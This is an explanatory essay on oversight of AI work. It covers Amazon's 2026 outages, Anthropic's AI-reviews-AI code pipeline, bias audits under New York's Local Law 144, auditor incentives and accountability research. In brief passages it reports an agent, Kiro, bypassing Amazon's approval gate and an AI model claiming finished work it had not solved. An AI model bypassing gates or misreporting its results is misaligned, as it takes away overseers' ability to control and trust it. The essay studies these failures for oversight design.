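In early March, Amazon's shopping website and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not check out or see prices. More than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment". The Financial Times then obtained a briefing note for a 10 March meeting, which listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents" in recent months. According to the newspaper, someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting (Roytburg,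 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Roytburg also cites documents obtained by CNBC, in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

Amazon said only one of the incidents reviewed at the meeting involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

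Both accounts could be accurate, because the briefing note concerned a trend over several months, while Amazon was describing outages from about a week. Amazon did not identify which outage involved the bad advice, so it is unclear whether AI played any part in the six-hour failure. Amazon also called the cause of the incident "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept because inaccurate advice from an AI tool is an AI error, even if the tool took it from an old page and the engineer should have checked it.

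The reports also disagree about a sign-off rule. According to the Financial Times article, Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers "require" more senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes. Ars Technica (2026) published a version with the words "will now require", which would mean the rule was new. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements are false. Treadwell may have been restating an existing practice, but this is unclear from the published accounts.

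Any such rule would take up senior staff's time. If a senior engineer has eight junior colleagues who each make two AI-assisted changes a day, and each review takes 30 minutes, the reviews take eight hours a day. Amazon had laid off about 30,000 corporate employees since October 2025, and engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left them with more urgent incidents each day. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* quotes one long-standing employee who called the daily workload "untenable".

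Amazon kept encouraging AI use, and in May it was ranking developers by how much they used it. By June, its top security engineer was arguing that human approval breaks down under repetition, according to *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026). In the October guidance, Terkowitz preferred to measure engineers' work by long-term outcomes but conceded that these can take time to appear and are difficult to measure. Outsiders would need Amazon's incident rates before and after March to judge whether its response to the outages worked.

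### Inside the AI laboratories

Anthropic has given the fullest public account of how it replaces human review. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese news report, summarises a post that the company published on 15 October 2026 about the team that builds Claude Code. Claude writes about 90 per cent of that team's code. Changes to Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. If each change took 30 minutes to read, almost 1,900 people would need a full eight-hour day to read 30,000 of them.

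On the Claude Code team, Claude first runs the tests, and a separate agent reviews the change without having seen the earlier work. After further automated tests, several AI agents search for bugs and others vote on each finding. Any finding that survives blocks the merge until someone fixes it or gives a reason for dismissing it. An AI classifier then sorts the change by risk:

- **Low risk**, such as documentation or features only employees can use: no human approval.
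- **Medium risk**, which includes ordinary product changes: one person's approval.
- **High risk**: two people's approval.

A second classifier can trigger human review even when the first does not. New features usually go to Anthropic's staff first, then to the public in stages, and the team can switch many of them off without a new release.

Between June and September, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that had to be reverted fell by over 40 per cent. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by 40 per cent, the number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth. The team also tracks its incident rate, which covers some of the harm that reverts don't capture. If the revert and incident rates both rise, the team treats that as a sign that it has only moved human work elsewhere.

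These figures come from Anthropic, which sells a version of the review system. The design also depends heavily on Claude, which both writes and reviews the code. The reviewing agent starts without the first agent's conversation, but it may still miss the same errors. If a dangerous change contains an error that both agents miss, and the classifier marks the change as low risk, it can be released without a second person reading it.

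Google DeepMind described more human involvement in October 2026. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A developer can steer an agent by telling it what to build, without reading the result, so the figure does not show how many changes people checked. It also cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's approval rules, which concern who has to agree before a merge.

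### Sign-off and its alternatives

Senior sign-off takes a person's time for every change, so it takes more time as the volume of AI output grows, but an experienced engineer can question whether a change is a good idea at all. The approval also has to determine whether the change goes ahead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, after which a rejected change can still proceed, from a gate that the system enforces. In December, Kiro's permissions let it bypass Amazon's gate. A sign-off rule for AI-assisted code might also not have covered the March wiki incident, because the engineer had taken advice from an AI tool but, according to Amazon, had not used AI-written code.

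Limited permissions would have been the surest protection in December. They stop an agent from deleting a live system however badly it reasons, which an instruction cannot guarantee. But the agent then has to ask for help more often, and people who receive many similar requests may start approving them automatically. Limited permissions also don't prevent faults in the code that the agent is allowed to write.

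Automated tests can catch some of that code, and rerunning them takes almost no human time. In an experiment Jarmak describes, one AI model submitted work in every trial, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44 per cent of them. An agent's report that it has finished is therefore poor evidence that it has solved the task. Tests of proposed code would probably not have stopped Kiro, though, because it acted directly on a running system.

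Staged release helps most with faults that are obvious once customers use the software. If a faulty deployment reaches 1 per cent of customers and the team withdraws it after an hour, it does about one six-hundredth of the harm it would do if it reached everyone for six hours. Staged release works only if the system can separate the first customers from the rest, which is difficult when a change affects a database they all share.

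Tests and staged releases can handle many routine changes, so reviewers can concentrate on changes that could do lasting damage. A team with five reviewer hours for 20 changes could spend 45 minutes on each of the six that affect payments, customer data or permissions. It could use the remaining half hour to fully review one of the other 14, chosen at random, to test whether it is sorting changes correctly.

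## Audit: inspecting the system instead of each output

A software team that fully reviews a randomly chosen low-risk change is mostly checking whether its method of sorting changes by risk works. An auditor does the same kind of check on a whole system or process. An audit needs stated criteria, evidence, an auditor who did not produce the work, and someone to decide what happens if the system falls short.

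An insurer might use an AI system to draft letters about claims. An auditor could draw 300 of last quarter's letters at random, compare each with the customer's policy, and report to the board if more than 1 per cent misstate what the policy covers. This audit would include 300 verifications, one for each letter. If the auditor checked only that an employee had approved each letter, it would still be an audit, but it would cover the approvals and could miss errors in every letter.

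Audits usually come too late to correct the outputs they sample, but they can help prevent later errors. For example, an insurer that finds 4 per cent of its letters are wrong can fix the system.

Who conducts the audit affects both what the auditor can see and what follows from it:

| Kind | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor can see | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The organisation | Potentially everything | Managers can delay, change or withdraw the system |
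| Outside audit that the firm pays for | Usually the organisation | Whatever the contract or law provides | A report or certificate, sometimes private |
| Regulator's inspection | The state | Whatever the law can compel | Orders and penalties |
| Uninvited scrutiny | Researchers or journalists choose themselves | Public documents, and the system if they can use it | Publicity, which may prompt any of the others |

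Deloitte Australia's chief risk officer directed an internal review. Chris Rudge, who exposed the firm's invented sources, was an outsider working uninvited and without set criteria, so his scrutiny fell short of an audit. Uninvited scrutiny depends least on the organisation's goodwill, but it can cover only material that outsiders can obtain.

### Auditing from the inside

The best-known method for internal audits of AI comes from *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. It draws on aerospace, medicine and finance, where engineers document risks before a product goes into use. Auditors first set the scope, including the harms the system might cause, and map who is building it and whom it affects. They then collect documents such as descriptions of the training data, test the system, and weigh the results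 against the organisation's principles. The audit can end with a plan to reduce the risks or a decision not to launch.

Internal auditors can see unfinished systems and private records, so they can stop a fault before it reaches anyone. But they work for the company whose launch they might delay. Raji and colleagues illustrated internal auditing with an invented case, a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. The example explains the procedure but doesn't show how many errors an audit catches.

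Formal standards now cover much of what the method covers, though nothing has replaced it outright. The main one is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its use of AI. The organisation must assess risks and effects on people, monitor performance, conduct internal audits and correct failures. An outside body can then certify that it meets the standard.

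The certificate covers the management system, not the accuracy of any output. A certification auditor would ask who at the insurer is responsible for the letters, how the firm assessed their risks and what it did about complaints. The auditor might read some letters to check that the procedures work, but the standard sets no maximum error rate for them. In principle, an insurer could be certified while using a tool that gets one letter in 20 wrong, if it had assessed that risk by its own criteria and was managing it.

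Certification could still reveal a missing process, such as the measurement of AI's effect on audit quality that the UK accounting firms failed to do. A client choosing a supplier would learn more from the supplier's measured error rate on similar work than from its certification.

### One hiring tool, from scope to remedy

Since July 2023, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* has barred employers from using certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also notify candidates and publish a summary of the results. The city's rule includes a worked example in which an employer wants to use software to read CVs and choose whom to interview.

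The employer first has to decide whether the law applies. It does if the software's output is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule a person's conclusion. If the employer gives the software's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight, the law does not apply.

The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The employer still commissions the audit. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave much to the auditor's discretion, including how to get access to the algorithm and how to interpret the evidence.

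The central measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women get through, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.8. For a tool that scores candidates without selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US regulators have long used, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination, but New York's law sets no minimum ratio.

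In the city's example, the vendor supplies records of 2,571 applicants to several employers. The auditor compares the sexes, then racial and ethnic groups, then combinations of the two. The ratio is 0.98 for women and 0.84 for Black applicants. The lowest ratio is 0.79, for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor could also leave this group out, because it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

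The example itself contains a mistake that anyone could have found by adding up the rows. One table shows the tool selecting 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.97. A second table, which also divides applicants by sex, shows it selecting 172 of 395, which gives 0.84. The first table has only 13 more applicants than the second but 32 more selections, so they cannot both be right. The city's totals for men and women agree with the second table, so the more favourable figure, 0.97, is probably wrong.

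Under Local Law 144, employers can stop after publishing the audit results, because the city's guidance does not require them to act on those results, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. They may still face pressure to act, since a December 2025 amendment to New York State's human rights law expressly allows claims over discriminatory effects without proof of intent.

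A fuller audit would also cover the remedy. Suppose the ratio for women had been 0.65, and the auditor found that the software deducted points for gaps in employment, which are more common among mothers. The vendor could remove the deduction. The auditor would then rerun the tool on the same CVs, check that the change had not harmed another group, and repeat the test on new applicants some months later. If the ratio stayed low and the employer could not justify the criterion, it would need to stop using the tool.

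Even then, the audit would miss many AI errors. Given enough applicants, a tool would have impact ratios close to 1 if it chose interviewees by lottery, ignored the second page of every CV, or invented qualifications equally often for every group. The required figures don't cover age or disability, and they don't show whether the tool rejected a particular candidate for a false reason. To find those errors, an auditor would have to compare a sample of the tool's decisions with the CVs.

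### What employers published

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The share that had posted an audit, under 5 per cent, is not a compliance rate, because some of the other employers may have used no such tool or may have given its output too little weight for the law to apply. An outsider cannot tell these employers from those breaking the law, so the researchers call the result "null compliance".

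For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every published audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The law requires a new audit every year for a tool that stays in use, but the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

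Many of the audits gave readers little information about the employer that published them. Auditors may pool records from several employers, and readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from that employer. Two companies can use the same software with different cut-off scores and get very different results. When there are too few historical records, auditors may use test data, as 16 per cent of the reports did. In some of these, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores tend to produce similar rates for every group, whatever the real tool does.

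Missing information was also common. Some 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of at least some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants have no recorded group, and the tool selected s of the n known members of a particular group, that group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower figure assumes that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and were rejected, and the upper one that they all belonged to it and were selected. The city's example leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. The tool selected 170 of the 390 applicants known to be Black, so the formula gives a selection rate between 27 and 66 per cent for Black applicants. Dividing that by the known rate for white applicants shows that the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

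The researchers acknowledge that those extremes are unlikely. When they assumed the worst case for each group, 70 per cent of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28 per cent when they assumed that the applicants whose backgrounds were unknown had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest. Employers did publish unfavourable results, as 53 per cent of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. But one auditor declared that tools had "passed" despite lacking demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

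### A second look at the regulator's work

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the state comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department reviewed what 32 companies had published and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems.

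The department relied mainly on complaints but received very few. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75 per cent of their calls about hiring tools went to the wrong place. Few candidates would have known to complain anyway, because someone who never gets an interview cannot see the selection rates. The department also had an arrangement for technical help from the city's technology office but did not use it consistently, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

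The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a year of it could cost an employer over $500,000. But the fines do little to deter employers if the department rarely finds a violation. As of 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. Its resources have also grown, and in September 2026 it announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). Instead of an audit, Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell candidates and staff about the tool and the data it uses.

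### Changing who pays the auditor

When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a conflict of interest, because a reputation for leniency may win it more business. Better enforcement would not remove this conflict. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where highly polluting plants must submit a yearly emissions audit.

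Under the existing system, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certification. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

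The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new arrangement for two years. These plants had to accept a randomly chosen auditor. A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

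Auditors under the old system had often reported false readings. For particles in chimney smoke, they reported 7 per cent of readings above the legal limit, while the repeated measurements showed 59 per cent above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

Such false reports fell by about 80 per cent under the new arrangement. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from attracting better firms. Average pollution from the plants also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Nearly all of that reduction came from the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator often threatened to close such plants or cut off their power.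 The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that it mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 and a benefit of $7,300 per plant. They also warn that the gains might shrink over time if the engineers who repeated the readings began colluding with the auditors.

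The design would transfer fairly easily to New York's bias audits. A second firm could recalculate a random fifth of the 116 published audits, or about 23, from the original applicant records. That would expose random scores and faulty arithmetic. The design would work less well where people disagree about what to measure. Gujarat's engineers could put the same kind of instrument in the same chimney, but no instrument measures whether an AI system's legal advice is sound. Two auditors who use the same flawed test will agree. The Gujarat regulator also had legal limits to enforce and often punished serious violations, whereas a poor impact ratio does not violate Local Law 144.

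### Independent verification organisations

Several US states are now trying to create a profession of AI auditors. An independent verification organisation is a licensed body of experts that assesses whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety and trustworthiness. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such bodies would need. The researchers belong to organisations that work on AI evaluation, so they have an interest in the field's growth, but they criticise how it is developing.

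They compare the independence of today's AI evaluators with that of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could take its securities to another. They would bar evaluators from selling a company advice on fixing the faults found in an evaluation, and from assessing a company in which the evaluators or their close family hold shares.

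Their funding plan resembles the Gujarat reform. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluator. The evaluator's pay would not depend on a favourable result or rise with the number of failures found. An evaluator paid for every failure would have a reason to exaggerate doubtful ones. That problem does not arise when an employer pays reviewers for each seeded error they catch, because the employer knows exactly which errors it planted.

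Competent evaluators may be harder to find than money. Few people are qualified, and many of them share professional and social circles with the developers' staff, so assigning evaluators at random would not guarantee a fresh view. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding test cases in evaluators' ordinary work, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. They would also license each evaluating organisation only for particular kinds of work, so one qualified to assess classroom tutors could not automatically assess cybersecurity.

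Evaluators need two sets of records, which different companies usually hold. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, while the organisation using the model has complaints, logs and evidence of what staff do with it. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside software supplier and could not give the state's auditors complete and timely data. They propose that an evaluator specify the necessary evidence before testing and that an arbitrator settle disputes over access. The evaluator could also report that the evidence was insufficient, so a company could not pass by withholding it.

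Each finding would apply only to one version of a system in one use. This is sensible, because a tool that drafts emails safely may be unfit to screen job applicants, but repeated assessments are expensive. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's releases at about two months, so an organisation that always adopted the newest model could need six reassessments a year. Most of the supporting bodies in their plan, such as the fund administrator and the certifiers, do not yet exist.

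Legislation is moving faster than these institutions. A California law passed in September 2026 lets organisations apply for official status as verifiers, but does not require any developer to use one. Connecticut will run a pilot with up to five organisations. Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo annual outside audits from 2028. Those audits concern catastrophic risks, and Kalkar and colleagues object that this emphasis neglects the more common harms that occur when organisations use AI. For example, a model could pass a test of whether it helps users make biological weapons and still invent a citation in a consulting report.

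### What AI developers let outsiders examine

Outsiders still mostly need the leading developers' consent to examine them. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, with access similar to an employee's, and examine models before release. Anthropic then arranged for the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice.

Like an internal auditor, an evaluator inside the company can see much more than a researcher using the public product. Kalkar and colleagues object that the developer still controls the terms. Disputes have already arisen over what evaluators may publish, and short deadlines can weaken their tests. Anthropic has promised "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", but that wording doesn't specify who decides how much is enough.

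In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making outside scrutiny a legal duty. His plan would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The government could block dangerous training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. The legal duty would answer the objection that evaluators are there only by invitation, though their independence would still depend on who chose and paid them.

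David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. Amodei's company would have to obey the rules it proposes, but it could probably afford to comply more easily than a smaller rival. That is a reason to look closely at who the duties cover, but not an argument against outside testing itself.

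International commitments are weaker. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that they promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so an outside auditor would have no agreed standard for failing a model. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

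## Accountability and liability: who answers, and whether it makes people check

An audit can show how often a system fails, but not who has to answer for a failure. "Responsible" has several meanings, and a different party may be responsible for the same error in each sense.

Suppose an insurer's AI system drafts a letter refusing a flood claim from a customer who had paid for flood cover. The software supplier had loaded an out-of-date list of policy clauses. A claims handler with 90 seconds for each letter approves the refusal, and the customer takes the story to a newspaper, which names the handler.

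| Relation to the error | What it means | Who, in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Doing something without which the error would not have happened | Mainly the supplier, which loaded the old list |
| Responsibility | Having the task of getting it right | The handler, who approves letters |
| Accountability | Having to explain oneself to someone who can judge and impose consequences | The head of claims, who answers to the board |
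| Blame | Other people's belief that someone is at fault, whether or not it is fair | The handler, in the newspaper |
| Liability | A legal obligation to compensate or bear a penalty | The insurer, which owes the customer the money |

A lawyer who works alone and cites an invented case in a court filing occupies every row of the table except possibly the first. In a large organisation, different people occupy those rows, and the person best placed to prevent the error may have little to lose from it.

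The political scientist Mark Bovens, quoted in the New Zealand Office of the Auditor-General's *Planning for, managing, and evaluating public accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship in which those who judge can also ask questions. An AI system can cause an error, be blamed for it and even generate an explanation. But an employer cannot discipline it in any way that matters to it, so a person or an organisation has to be accountable.

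### When expecting to explain oneself helps

Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the psychological research on when accountability improves judgement in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999). People think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience must also be reasonably well informed, interested in both accuracy and how people reached their judgement, and entitled to ask for an explanation.

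Each condition rules out an easier way of responding to accountability. People who know what the audience thinks can just agree with it. People who have already committed themselves tend to look for reasons they were right, and those who regard the audience as illegitimate may hold their position more stubbornly or stop trying. Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice".

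Ordinary office review often doesn't meet these conditions. A claims handler whose manager wants the queue cleared knows what the manager would like to hear. A consulting firm that has to explain a published report is defending a position it has already committed to. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with account managers, researchers and creative staff from advertising agencies, found that accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

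### Answering for the process or the result

An employer can hold the handler accountable for the process, by asking whether they opened the customer's policy, or for the outcome, by asking whether the letter was right.

When errors are rare, a handler's results are weak evidence of how carefully they checked. If 1 letter in 100 is wrong, a handler who approves 40 letters a month without reading them will approve no wrong letters in about two months out of three. Another handler may read every policy and still miss a mistake that nobody could have found. Judging handlers by how they check avoids rewarding the first and punishing the second.

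In laboratory experiments, process accountability has mostly worked better than outcome accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) cites studies in which process accountability led people to search for information more thoroughly, judge probabilities more accurately and put less money into failing projects. Outcome accountability did better in one set of tasks that called for holistic judgement. That finding may apply to questions such as whether a report's recommendations make sense.

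Patil and colleagues doubt that the laboratory results carry over to organisations. Participants usually didn't know which procedures their evaluators approved of, so they had to find a method they could defend to anyone, whereas an employee normally has a checklist and can satisfy it without thinking. The experimenters may also have made process accountability more pleasant than outcome accountability. They often invited participants in the process groups to explain their reasoning in an interview, while some participants in the outcome groups only got a bonus for good results. People may respond differently to "we ask that you explain" than to "you will be required to explain".

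Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, considered whether to hold intelligence analysts accountable for process or outcomes. Process rules can become rituals for impressing superiors, but people can also manipulate outcomes. Managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid early for services to produce steady growth.

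They also point out that pressure can change which errors people make without making them better at telling good work from bad. A handler who fears approving a wrong letter can send every doubtful one to a supervisor. This will stop more errors, but it will also hold up many correct letters and give the supervisor more to check. An organisation that counts only the errors caught would mistake this for better judgement.

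Tetlock and Mellers describe a mixed system from finance, in which traders profit from good results only if they stay within limits on risk, and can lose their jobs for exceeding those limits even if they make money. For the claims handler, a mixed system might require a record that the policy was open on the screen before approval, which would discourage skipping the check. It might also require an independent recheck of a random sample of letters, which would show whether the check works.

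### Experiments with automated aids

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested the effects of accountability in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using a simplified flight task with an imperfect automated aid. Students who expected to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer of the errors that come from relying on the aid. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as speed, did not have the same effect. Employers who ask staff to account for their turnaround times should therefore not expect them to check better.

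*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a smaller experiment with a similar result. Fifty-two students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but there was no such difference among those who were accountable.

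Unlike the students, professional pilots showed no significant effect of accountability instructions on their performance in a flight-simulator study that included automation failures. The instructions may have added little because airline pilots already answer for every flight. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors, but this is only a correlation. Conscientious people may both feel accountable and check more, in which case an employer could not get people to check more by making them feel accountable.

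*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) studied the question using an office task. Ninety-three people, 90 per cent of them full-time students, acted as personnel staff and chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, a dashboard rated the ten applicants and got three wrong. It overrated two who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

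One group received basic instructions. A second also read that similar systems had made errors and that checking all the relevant information was essential. A third read that European data-protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

The third group did feel more responsible, scoring 3.5 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6 in the basic group. But they didn't check significantly more. In the first task they opened an average of 10.5 of the most detailed pages, compared with 8.3 in the basic group. The group that had read about errors opened 15.2, which was significantly more than the basic group.

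With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment's estimates are imprecise. The margin of error for the responsibility message ran from 4 fewer pages to 8 more, so the message could have had no effect or nearly doubled the checking. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the warning about errors works better than the responsibility message. Neither message significantly improved the choice of applicants, perhaps because every group already picked more than four of the five right people. Even so, those who had read about errors rated their own decisions more highly.

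Across the four experiments, accountability seems most useful when people are held accountable for accuracy and can see what they need to check. The students in the flight task had reliable gauges in front of them, whereas Kupfer and colleagues' participants had to work out for themselves where a wrong rating might come from. A notice reminding staff that they remain responsible for AI output is easy to send, but it is the form of accountability with the least support.

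### An AI employee called ALEX-3

How an organisation describes its AI systems may also affect who feels accountable. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) reports that designers and developers who called AI a tool saw the final decision as theirs. A software engineer said, "I'm accountable, so I need to be able to stand behind the decision." Some companies now give their AI agents names, job titles and places on the organisation chart.

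In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied how presenting AI as an employee affects managers' review of its work. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23 per cent of whom said that their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation chart. In an experiment about a week later, managers had 20 minutes to review five job descriptions or budget documents containing planted errors. The documents were identical, but some managers read that an AI tool had drafted them, some that the author was "ALEX-3", an AI employee who reported to them, and some that it was a human employee called Alex.

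Across all the managers, the researchers found no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The effect appeared among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on a chart. Compared with those who thought a tool had written the drafts, managers in this subgroup who thought ALEX-3 had written them:

- caught fewer errors, by 7 percentage points or about 16 per cent, which implies a fall from roughly 44 to 37 per cent of the errors
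- asked for additional review more often, by 22 points or about 44 per cent
- assigned 9 points less accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system.

Krass reports 813 reliable responses in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*. If 23 per cent of these came from firms with AI on the chart, the subgroup had about 187 people, or a little over 60 for each supposed author. That is enough to detect a large difference but not to measure it precisely. If the label made no difference to anyone else, the effect on the whole sample would be about 1.6 points, which would be easy to miss.

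Randomly assigning the labels makes the comparison within the subgroup fair, but it doesn't show that the organisation chart made these managers susceptible, because firms with AI on the chart also tended to be larger and were more often in technology or finance. It is also unclear whether the researchers planned to examine this subgroup. The public part of the registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists several characteristics that the team balanced across the groups. The organisation chart is not among them, but the full analysis plan is private. A subgroup that researchers choose after seeing the data is much more likely to produce a chance result.

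Popular accounts often omit the limitation to a subgroup. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, which summarises a Harvard Business Review article by members of the team, states that managers found 18 per cent fewer errors in a study of more than 1,200 people. It also gives the same 9-point and 8-point shifts in accountability that the March draft reports for the subgroup alone. A summary by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues omits the limitation too, and Fortune (2026) reported that the practice was making human employees worse at their jobs. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* includes the limitation and reports that the team released the paper in July with a new subtitle, *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*. It still puts the fall in errors caught at about 16 per cent.

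The increase in requests for further review is the most worrying finding, if it holds up. These managers caught fewer errors and passed the documents on, so they were not simply trusting ALEX-3. The next reviewer may assume that a manager has already read the documents carefully. Managers can easily pass work on when they lose nothing by doing so. Krass reports that 98 per cent of the comparison group asked for another review when it was free and 45 per cent when it carried a cost.

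Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap between who people hold accountable and who can actually be held accountable. One manager told them that when the company's AI agent, Kevin, makes an error, people ask why Kevin made it. Kevin has no salary or reputation to lose, so if everyone treats the error as Kevin's, nobody bears the consequences. Wiles recommends that each agent have a named owner who answers for what it does.

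### Blame without control

Naming an owner can lead to unfair blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human who had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

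In March 2018, for example, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking in self-driving mode and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

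The remaining operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. The safety board found that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators contributed. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

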